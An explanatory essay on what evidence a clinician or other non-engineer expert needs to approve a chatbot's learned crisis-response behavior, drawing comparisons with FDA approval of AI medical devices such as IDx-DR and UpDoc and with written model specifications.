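# What evidence would let a non-engineer domain expert approve a learned safety behavior

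## What a domain expert is asked to approve

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to respond in particular ways when a conversation turns dangerous, and they increasingly ask non-engineers to judge the result. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to one update of how ChatGPT answers people in distress. They were judging a learned behavior, which comes from a model's training rather than from a rule written in code. These clinicians are domain experts, meaning they are qualified in the field where the model will be used (such as medicine, law or regulation) but not in machine learning. An approval is a recorded decision by an accountable person that a behavior is acceptable for a stated use, with known remaining risk.

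For example, a chatbot might have to recognize a suicidal crisis or a medical emergency and direct the person to help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 hotline in the US, Samaritans in the UK, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. Similarly, if someone asks which antacid works fastest for a tight chest and an aching jaw, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance.

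### A written rule and a trained tendency

A programmer could build the crisis behavior as a rule: if a message contains any phrase on this list, show the hotline number. A psychiatrist can read the list in an afternoon, add or remove phrases, and know how the program will respond to each one. She will also see that no list can cover every case. People in crisis often use none of the listed words, and a request that looks ordinary can mean something else after an hour of despairing messages. Warning signs may even be spread across separate conversations, a problem that OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses.

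The therapy chatbot Woebot came close to the programmed kind. Woebot Health wrote that its writers had crafted everything the chatbot could say, that its clinicians had reviewed it, and that the conversation was structured as a very complex decision tree. But the chatbot also had a learned part. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) reports a randomized trial that compared the rules-based Woebot with a version that generated some of its text. Both versions ran every free-text message through a trained classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to catch "concerning language". The people who labeled its training examples used a one-sentence definition, which covered clear intent to harm oneself or others and mention of such an act in the recent past. A clinician can quickly judge that definition, and might ask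 what counts as recent. She cannot tell from it which messages the classifier will catch, because the classifier learned from the labeled examples rather than from the definition.

Woebot Health also describes a design in which a language model only classifies what the user has written and routes the user to replies written by people. An expert can approve those replies by reading them, but the routing is still a learned behavior.

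In a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the reply is learned as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes how. A model is a network of simple calculating units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Developers first run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. At this stage, a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text. Further training shapes how it answers. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm "rewards" desirable outputs and "penalizes" undesirable ones by adjusting the weights again.

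Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains crisis behavior this way. In a December 2025 post on user well-being, the company said its idea of an "appropriate" answer comes partly from people's feedback on how Claude should act and partly from data that Anthropic generates from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts.

Suppose that during training the model receives a veiled message about suicide and replies with cheerful advice about sleep. That answer scores badly, so the training algorithm slightly adjusts a great many of the model's weights to make similar answers less likely. A reply that takes the danger seriously and offers a helpline scores well, and the algorithm makes such replies more likely. After many rounds, the model usually gives the better kind of reply, even to messages that weren't in its training. Nobody writes down a rule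 during this process, which only changes the weights, and the same weights also produce the model's poems and tax advice.

Neither the domain expert nor the engineers can look up a learned safety behavior. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that ordinary software does what it does because a person programmed it, whereas generative AI systems are, in a co-founder's phrase, "grown more than they are built". Researchers who look inside a model find billions of numbers, and nobody can say precisely why it produces one word rather than another. Engineers know what went into the training and can run far more tests than a clinician can, but those tests only show how the model behaved on those occasions.

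Many chatbots have a system prompt, a readable set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic publishes Claude's, which includes guidance on sensitive topics, and a clinician should read it. But how reliably the model follows these instructions depends on its training, so the prompt is good evidence of what Anthropic wants and weaker evidence of how Claude will respond to users.

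### Three questions inside one approval

The expert is therefore judging a tendency across a very large number of possible conversations. To approve it, she has to answer three questions, and her knowledge helps much more with some than with others.

*Is the desired behavior the right one?* This question is about the specification, the written statement of what the model should and should not do. Should the model offer a helpline at the first ambiguous remark, or first ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide? Should it keep talking after it has given the number? How should it respond to a novelist who wants a convincing scene? Clinicians face similar questions at work, and they don't need to know machine learning to answer these. But when OpenAI's clinicians rated whether particular responses were desirable, their agreement ranged from 71 to 77%. One expert's approval is therefore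 one defensible professional judgment, and it helps to record where colleagues would disagree.

*Does the model show the behavior often enough?* A learned behavior is a tendency, so the evidence has to be a count of how often the model shows it. The count comes from a test suite, which is a fixed set of cases, scoring rules and pass marks. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the model does not do what the specification requires. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the cases were. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations.

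What counts as "enough" is partly a clinical judgment. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million weekly users that is 1,500 people, and if the model fails 1% of them, it fails 15 people a week. If it also wrongly treated 1% of the other 998,500 as suicidal, nearly 10,000 people would get a crisis response they did not need. Screening tests involve the same trade-off, and an expert is well placed to judge which mixture of the two errors is tolerable. She should ask for both rates, because a model could avoid missing any crisis by offering the hotline to everybody.

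A domain expert who grades transcripts can judge whether a reply was reasonable given the user's words, which is worth knowing, but she cannot always tell whether the user was safe. Someone who types that they are "just so tired" may be short of sleep or close to suicide, and the two transcripts can be identical. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when two cases leave the same record but call for different verdicts, no checker who reads only the record can get both right.

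Stamina also limits how much an expert can check personally. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot that advises teachers. Teaching experts made the scoring criteria more precise, but scoring whole conversations, with a written justification each time, was so tedious that the developers took over. An expert who approves a failure rate will often rely on scores assigned by someone else or by another model.

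*Will the model keep showing the behavior with real users, in rare cases and in later versions?* Clinical knowledge is of little help with this question. A psychiatrist can suggest unusual presentations for the tests to include, but she can't tell from good transcripts how the model will behave outside them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. OpenAI gave an example in August 2025. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards, because parts of the safety training can degrade in long exchanges. A clinician who had reviewed only short conversations would have had no reason to suspect this problem. OpenAI has since reported improvement in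 long ones.

Updates make approval harder. A phrase list changes only when someone edits it, and the expert can read the edit. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a model's behavior can change with no visible change to the surrounding product's code, because the supplier may release a new version or a developer may revise the prompts or the documents the model draws on. A clinic could approve a chatbot in March and have one that behaves differently in June without changing anything itself. Here the expert depends on other people's commitments to tell her about changes, rerun the tests, and monitor behavior after release.

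### Approving in advance and checking each output

Much of what people call human oversight of AI is checking individual outputs as they appear. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight and give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which people watch a system's behavior over many cases and retrain or redesign it when necessary.

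The crisis chatbot's reply reaches the user within seconds and no clinician reads it first, which leaves little room for the kind of check a radiologist makes. OpenAI uses classifiers to block some responses that go against the safety training, and Anthropic uses them to display a banner with crisis resources. These classifiers are also learned, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its own sometimes underestimate the severity of what they scan. Whoever approves the chatbot is accepting a great many replies that do not exist yet, so safety depends more on that approval than it would in radiology, where a person also checks the output.

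Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee better results. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Careful approval in advance, with systemic oversight afterwards, may protect users better than a tired reviewer who clicks through every output.

### What makes an approval more than a signature

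An approval needs to state its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting it covers. The Woebot trial, for example, enrolled English-speaking adults in the US and excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. Afterwards the study team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. This is good evidence that the replies follow those four rules with those users, but it is no evidence of how they would serve a person in crisis, because the trial excluded such people and the classifier kept any concerning message it caught from reaching the language model. The statement of use should also name the configuration. Anthropic, for example, runs its crisis evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying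 tendencies more clearly, but its users interact with the model with the prompt in place.

The expert also needs a claim that could turn out false. Almost no transcript could disprove "The chatbot responds to distress with care." A tester could disprove a more specific claim, such as "When an adult writing in English states an intention to end their life, whether in the first message or the hundredth, the next reply gives a working local helpline in at least 995 of 1,000 test conversations." The numbers here are only illustrative. The claim's wording deserves as much of the expert's attention as the score. In the Woebot trial, one user said only that they were hungover, and the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." The reviewers noted the reply as undesired, but it still passed because it broke none of the four rules.

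The pass mark has to be set before anyone sees the results, because someone who already knows the score can easily choose a pass mark just below it. OpenAI reported that an updated model complied with the company's desired behavior in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't establish whether 91% on such hard cases is good enough for release.

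The expert also needs evidence she can challenge. She should be able to read the failures as well as the average score, add cases of her own, and ask who did the scoring. She can do all this without reading the model's weights. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theory of how managers come to authorize AI-assisted decisions, treats requiring the approver to reconstruct every operation of the model as unfeasible and not necessarily informative. On that account, the approver does need access to the relevant uncertainty and "an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action".

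The power to refuse is the condition that organizations can most easily leave out. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Li and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of operators who lack adequate evidence, time and powers and then take a disproportionate share of the blame. OpenAI lists its 170 clinicians' tasks as writing ideal responses, analyzing the model's responses, rating them for safety, and giving high-level guidance. These tasks bear on what the behavior should be and how often the model shows it. The list does not include deciding whether the update could go out, and a clinician who objected to the update could have offered an opinion but could not have vetoed it.

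## How medical regulators approve machine-learning devices

A medical regulator can stop a release, unlike the clinicians who advised OpenAI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The agency's list of authorized AI devices begins in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a June briefing for Congress, puts the total at about 1,450. Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) puts it above 1,600 by September.

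Whether the FDA would review a crisis chatbot depends on what its maker says it is for. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A company that sold clinics a chatbot for detecting suicidal crises would probably need FDA authorization. General assistants such as ChatGPT, which people in crisis also use, were released to the public without it.

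### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a company must submit before it can sell a device. Most moderate-risk devices (Class II) take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance, but the two devices don't have to work in the same way. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

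A new kind of device that poses low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its manufacturer files a De Novo request. The FDA judges the device on its own evidence. If it grants the request, it creates a new legal category and attaches conditions, called special controls, that later devices of the same type must also meet. High-risk devices (Class III) need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must produce clinical evidence.

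Almost every AI device has taken the 510(k) route, mainly because the FDA has usually placed AI devices in Class II. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, including 877 clearances under 510(k), 22 De Novo decisions and only two premarket approvals. Other reasons are that the route does not oblige a company to test its product on patients and that predicates are easy to find, since three-quarters of the devices are in radiology and each cleared device can become a predicate. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) lists this reliance on predicates among the barriers to rigorous evaluation, along with poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at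 several hospitals. Windecker and colleagues point out that a company may even choose a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

A reviewer of a 510(k) submission asks whether a product is similar enough to one the FDA already accepts, which is an easier test than whether it is good enough by itself. If a program that spots suicidal messages using a list of phrases were on the market, the maker of a learned chatbot could name it as the predicate for comparison. The decision would then depend on whether free conversation raises new safety questions, which a psychiatrist could help judge.

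### What the file contains

The FDA's draft guidance describes what a company should submit for an AI device. The file for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is a good real example. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of its De Novo decision, dated April 2018. A physician could judge some items in the summary unaided but would have to take others largely on trust.

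IDx-DR is intended to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, in adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It works with one model of camera. A physician can judge all of this directly. The draft guidance also calls for a description of who will operate the device, in what setting, and how much of the usual clinical work it automates.

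A description of the study data lets a physician judge whether the patients resemble her own. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, the median age was 59, and 28.6% of participants were African American. But she has no way to confirm from the description that the developers kept the test cases separate from the training cases. The word "validation" can also mislead her, because AI developers often use it for a tuning step during training, while the FDA reserves it for confirming that the finished device meets its requirements. If a company quotes a "validation accuracy", she should ask which meaning it intends.

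Device performance is measured on held-out cases, which were not used to train the model. The results are usually reported as sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device does not flag). Physicians use both figures for ordinary screening tests, so they can judge whether a pass mark is high enough and whether the method for establishing the right answers was sound. IDx also tested repeatability. Twenty-four people each went through the full imaging procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras. The device gave the same output every time for 23 of them, and its output differed once for the other.

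A human-factors study tests whether the intended users can operate the device. IDx wanted staff who had never photographed an eye to be able, after four hours of training, to get four usable images from at least 80% of patients. They did so for 96%. A physician can judge such a study well because it concerns people like her own staff.

In its risk analysis, the company lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and how it will control the risk. The FDA's summary lists three main risks for this type of device: a false alarm, a missed case, and an operator who supplies poor images. A physician can judge the harm in each, but needs an engineer to judge how likely a software fault is.

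A medical device's label contains its instructions and warnings. According to the label for IDx-DR, the device does not look for glaucoma, and a patient needs a retest or a referral if the device cannot produce a result. A physician can read the whole label and judge whether staff in a busy clinic would follow it.

The rest of the file, including software requirements, system architecture and cybersecurity, needs an engineer to review it. So does the description of the algorithm, although IDx-DR's is easier to follow than most. IDx-DR has separate detectors for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as small hemorrhages, and another learned algorithm combines their outputs into one result. A retina specialist would recognize the signs but couldn't say how a detector picks out a hemorrhage. The FDA based its conclusion that the benefits outweighed the risks on the accuracy that IDx measured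 in its trial.

### IDx-DR and its trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial of IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Between January and July 2017, the study enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Existing staff at each practice took photographs and ran them through the device. On the same visit, a certified photographer took a more extensive set with a different camera. Three experienced readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the second set without knowing the device's results, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

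The trial's safeguards matter because IDx paid for it. The company had to freeze the system before the first patient enrolled. An outside firm then held the software, images and results and denied IDx access to them until the data were final. A physician who reads the results cannot check that nobody adjusted the algorithm during the trial, but she can see who was responsible for preventing it.

The investigators discussed the pass marks with the FDA in advance: 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The device flagged 173 of the 198 people who had the disease, and sensitivity was 87.2% as estimated with the trial's statistical model. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 people without the disease. The investigators had recruited some people with high blood sugar to get enough cases, and they estimated specificity at 90.7% after correcting for this.

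The device passed, but its true sensitivity could be below 85%, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75% and a specificity under 77.5%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the device beats those lower figures, but much weaker evidence that its sensitivity is above 85%. In the investigators' worst case, where the device was wrong about 40 people whose reference grading was missing, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

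IDx-DR misses one case in eight, but ophthalmologists have missed more. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. IDx-DR also caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. The FDA added that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find a missed case. A physician can weigh all these arguments without knowing anything about neural networks. The FDA's argument would not help with a suicidal crisis, where there may be no later screening.

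An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues expected lower sensitivity in the clinic and suggest reasons including newly trained photographers, a stricter reference standard and less patient selection. A clinician who had seen only the laboratory result would have expected the device to miss three cases in a hundred, but it missed about thirteen in the trial. The trial was also limited because it excluded people who already reported persistent blurred vision or vision loss.

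The decision also set special controls that require later products to have clinical performance data, with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a competing eye-screening system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. A 510(k) clearance can therefore rest on good clinical evidence if the device category requires it. But a newer version of a device can also rely on an old trial. When the FDA cleared an updated IDx-DR in 2021, the record published by Innolitics referred back to the original trial for clinical data.

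### UpDoc, a fixed rule surrounded by conversation

In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software with a patient-facing large language model, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The FDA (2025) had issued the clearance, K253281, on December 23.

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician first sets up a plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The software works out the next dose from the clinician's plan and, by default, changes the dose by no more than 20% at a time. The predicate (the existing device UpDoc was compared with) was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients use by keypad.

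The public evidence for UpDoc is very different from IDx-DR's. In the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the entries for non-clinical performance and clinical studies both read "Not applicable". The FDA relied on software documentation and on usability tests in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. UpDoc's own summary states, "No clinical testing was performed."

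This is reasonable for the dose calculation. The calculation is deterministic, so the same readings under the same plan always produce the same dose. An endocrinologist can read the rule and work through some examples, much as a psychiatrist can read a phrase list, and engineers can check that the code follows the rule.

The FDA's decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model, and it gives no figure for how often the service correctly records what a patient has said. The company may well have given the FDA such figures, since the summary refers to testing across anticipated use scenarios, but an outside clinician has no way to know whether it did.

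A mistake in the conversation could matter even though the dosing rule is fixed. For example, a patient might report a blood sugar reading and add that their chest feels tight. If the software records a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, it must lock the dosing and tell the patient to seek medical attention. A clinician could quickly approve this sensible rule. But if the conversational part records only the blood sugar reading, the software calculates the next dose as if the patient felt fine. Woebot Health's design, in which a language model routes users to human-written replies, has the same weakness.

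McGuireWoods describes the clearance as a viable pathway for devices that include patient-facing language models. On the public record, the FDA approved only a fixed dosing rule with a conversation around it, and no test of the learned part was reported. Two weeks before UpDoc's announcement, a Congressional Research Service briefing said that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. Nothing in the decision summary would have contradicted that. The briefing also mentions a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI that received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation in March 2026, which did not authorize its sale. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how it should regulate such devices.

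### Approving changes in advance

UpDoc's clearance also covers a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and their tests and which the regulator approves in advance. Device law assumes that a product stays much the same after authorization and normally requires a new submission for a significant change, which suits software badly. The FDA proposed change plans for AI devices in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. These plans partly solve the problem of the clinic that approves a chatbot in March and has a different one by June, because the company must state beforehand what it may change and how it will check the result.

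UpDoc's plan allows five kinds of change:

- new default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for fasting blood sugar or the list of low-blood-sugar symptoms
- additional insulin products
- additional dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- changes to the interface, including Spanish and Mandarin versions
- new ways to enter data, including voice commands

Before each release, UpDoc must run automated tests of the individual pieces of code, of the pieces working together, and of older functions the change might have broken. The software must pass every test. Clinical experts review the change, and dosing must remain deterministic. Data that arrive by a new channel must exactly match what a person would have typed. The company must also tell users what has changed. If a change falls outside the plan, UpDoc must determine whether the change needs a new submission.

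A 100% pass mark makes sense for ordinary code. If the software gives 15 units of insulin when it should give 14, an engineer can find and fix the fault. A language model may recognize a symptom in one phrasing and miss it in another, so it could pass every test on a fixed list and still fail some patients.

None of the five categories mentions replacing or retraining the language model, the change a clinician might worry about most. The plan does allow instructions in Mandarin. If patients can then also describe their symptoms in Mandarin, the learned part must recognize symptoms in another language, and a physician should ask how often it catches a reported symptom in each language. The public summary gives no pass mark for that rate.

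### Devices without clinical studies

Many devices, like UpDoc, lack a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues found that the public documents reported one for 505 of the 903 devices (56%). For 218 devices (24%), the documents stated that there had been none, and for the other 180 they gave no information either way. Only 12 of the 505 studies were identifiably randomized, and about half had no reported design.

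*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers the public summaries of 691 devices. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and under 5% gave the participants' demographic characteristics. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had been through a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. IDx-DR's trial showed that the device detects the disease, but not that fewer people go blind as a result.

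*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product because of a fault. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

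A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link between missing clinical studies and recalls look weaker. It found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap narrowed after adjusting for many other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the study estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the difference. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined hardware and software, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this.

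The evidence suggests that untested devices are recalled more often, but it does not establish that the lack of testing is the cause. Recalls are also a poor measure of learned behavior, because they depend on somebody noticing a fault and tracing it to the product. If a chatbot misses a veiled reference to suicide, the person may close the window, and no one files a report.

The European Union gives outsiders even less information. A manufacturer there puts a CE mark on its device after a conformity assessment. For all but the lowest-risk products, this assessment includes a review of the technical file and the company's quality system by a private organization called a notified body. Windecker and colleagues note that there is no dedicated public list of AI devices with the mark. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review,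 reports that the EU's medical device regulation does not specify how to run a study of an AI device and that the responsibilities of study sponsors are unclear. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review.

### Why the method works best on narrow devices

IDx-DR analyzes four photographs from one type of camera and returns one of three outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or image quality too poor. Expert readers can establish the right answer for nearly every patient. A trial of a few hundred people can therefore cover most of what the device does, and a physician can read the results on one page. UpDoc's dose calculation is narrow in another way, because the clinician can read the rule.

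A crisis chatbot accepts any text and can reply with almost anything. But a company could separate out a narrow part of it, such as a detector that reads a conversation and reports only whether the person seems to be at risk. Researchers could test this detector much as IDx tested its device, with clinical interviews as the reference standard.

However, the physician would need to set very different pass marks. Nearly a quarter of the people in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, and about 73% of the device's positive results were correct. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with IDx-DR's accuracy would find about 1,300 of them and miss about 200. It would also flag some 93,000 other users, so only about one alert in 70 would be correct. That might be tolerable if an alert only added a helpline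 number to the reply, but not if it led to a call to the police.

The chatbot's reply is harder to test than the detector. A retina either has more than mild disease or it doesn't, but there can be several good replies to a frightened person and many more that are slightly wrong. Clinicians have to write down what counts as a good reply before anyone can measure how often the chatbot gives one.

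## Written specifications and worked examples

The requirement that a chatbot "respond safely to suicidal users" is too vague to test a model against, though every psychiatrist would agree with it. One reviewer might pass a reply because it gives a helpline number, and another might fail it because it then changes the subject. A specification has to settle such disagreements before anyone measures the model. A domain expert can also judge the specification more fully than anything else in an approval file, because it is in ordinary language and concerns her own field.

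### From an aim to clauses

To turn the aim into clauses, the writers must decide which signs should trigger a crisis reply, what that reply must and must never contain, and what the chatbot should do when the signs are unclear. They also have to consider the downsides of overreacting, which are easy to forget. A hotline number in every reply will annoy a crime novelist and may lead a grieving widow to stop mentioning her husband.

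Here is a short illustrative specification for a general chatbot whose users are adults in the United States writing in English. OpenAI has much longer guides of this kind, which it calls taxonomies.

- *Signs of danger.* The person expresses a wish to die, an intention or plan to end their life, or preparations such as a goodbye letter. These signs count anywhere in the conversation, and the chatbot considers them together even if they are many messages apart.
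- *Required reply.* The next reply acknowledges what the person has said, asks whether they are in immediate danger and gives the 988 number. The chatbot then keeps talking for as long as the person wants. If the person has already taken something or hurt themselves, the reply opens by telling them to call 911.
- *Forbidden content.* No reply contains information that would help someone choose or carry out a method, even if it also contains a helpline number. The chatbot does not help to write a suicide note.
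- *Unclear signs.* If a message could be either a sign of danger or an ordinary complaint, the chatbot asks one direct question about suicidal thoughts. If the person ignores the question, the chatbot gives the number once and returns to the original topic.
- *Overreaction.* Figures of speech, fiction, grief and academic questions do not trigger the required reply unless the person also shows a sign of danger.
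- *Medical emergencies.* If the person describes symptoms for which a triage nurse would call an ambulance, such as a tight chest and an aching jaw, the reply opens by telling them to call 911, whatever they asked.

A psychiatrist could review this in half an hour and would probably want changes. She might prefer the chatbot to ask about immediate danger before it offers a number, or object that "preparations" is too vague. She might also notice that nothing in the clauses above stops the chatbot from suggesting a different dose of an antidepressant. Zhou's testing framework for regulated software separates such out-of-scope advice, which can be wrong to give even if it is technically correct, from harmful advice.

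Each clause describes something that a reader could look for in a transcript. Many professional duties can't be checked this way. A duty to check on a patient next week, for example, concerns what a person does later, so no single reply can breach it. A hospital therefore can't simply give a company its code of ethics. To build a large set of test requests from professional codes, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026, *TenetBench*) first had to find the usable clauses. One reader went through 745 clauses and judged that the text of an answer could breach only 155 of them, about one in five. A second reader independently judged 162 clauses and agreed on about 88% of them.

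The layout of a specification can affect how a model applies it. Companies often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses against written criteria. Anichkov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers moved a policy's exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the top without changing their content. This changed up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts, beyond the usual variation between runs. A lawyer would consider the two versions equivalent, so whoever approves the wording should also approve the layout that the judge will read.

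### Detailed rules and broad values

A list of clauses covers only the cases its writers thought of. Suppose a woman asks the chatbot for ten letters to her daughter, one for each of the next ten birthdays. She may be terminally ill, about to deploy with the army, or planning her suicide. The specification above mentions goodbye letters, but a model could easily treat these as birthday letters and write all ten.

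OpenAI has moved toward broader guidance partly for this reason. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a reorganization of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The company wants models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The guidance now follows five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that minimizing harm covers firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that acting with care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. A model that had learned to attend to circumstances might ask the woman why she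 wants the letters now.

Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that few people would disagree with any of the five values but that they often conflict. This is a disadvantage for an approver. If a man with suicidal thoughts asks the chatbot to stop mentioning helplines, human agency is a reason to comply and harm minimization is a reason to keep mentioning them. A psychiatrist who approved both values might still not know which reply she had approved.

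The updated Spec still contains rules as well as values. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the red lines had not changed and that the chain of command, the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, had not fundamentally changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. An approver should therefore check the level of each clause as well as its wording. Users cannot override a root-level rule, but they can override a user-level principle by asking, and a guideline can be overridden even without an explicit request. If the crisis clause were a user-level principle, a person in crisis could override it by asking. Levels can also change between versions. The October update moved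 the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level.

As with laws, the wording of a rule doesn't always settle a case. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, uses the preamble to guide interpretation in such cases, much as a court might read a statute in light of its stated purpose. The October version adds a long discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a purely literal model fails in cases people did not anticipate, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. The same approach applies to the instructions in the Spec itself. The model therefore interprets the text the expert has approved, and she needs to see examples of how it does this.

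Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say they wrote *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* because there was little independent guidance for people who write such specs, and they list eight open problems. For a safety behavior, it makes sense to use narrow clauses for the dangers that clinicians can foresee and a short statement of purpose for everything else. An expert can approve the clauses one at a time, but she has to see how the statement of purpose applies in particular cases before she can approve it.

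### A specification is not evidence of compliance

Even a good specification describes only what its writers intend. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the updated Spec. Unlike UpDoc's dosing rule, the Spec does not run as code, so the only way to know how often a model follows it is to measure.

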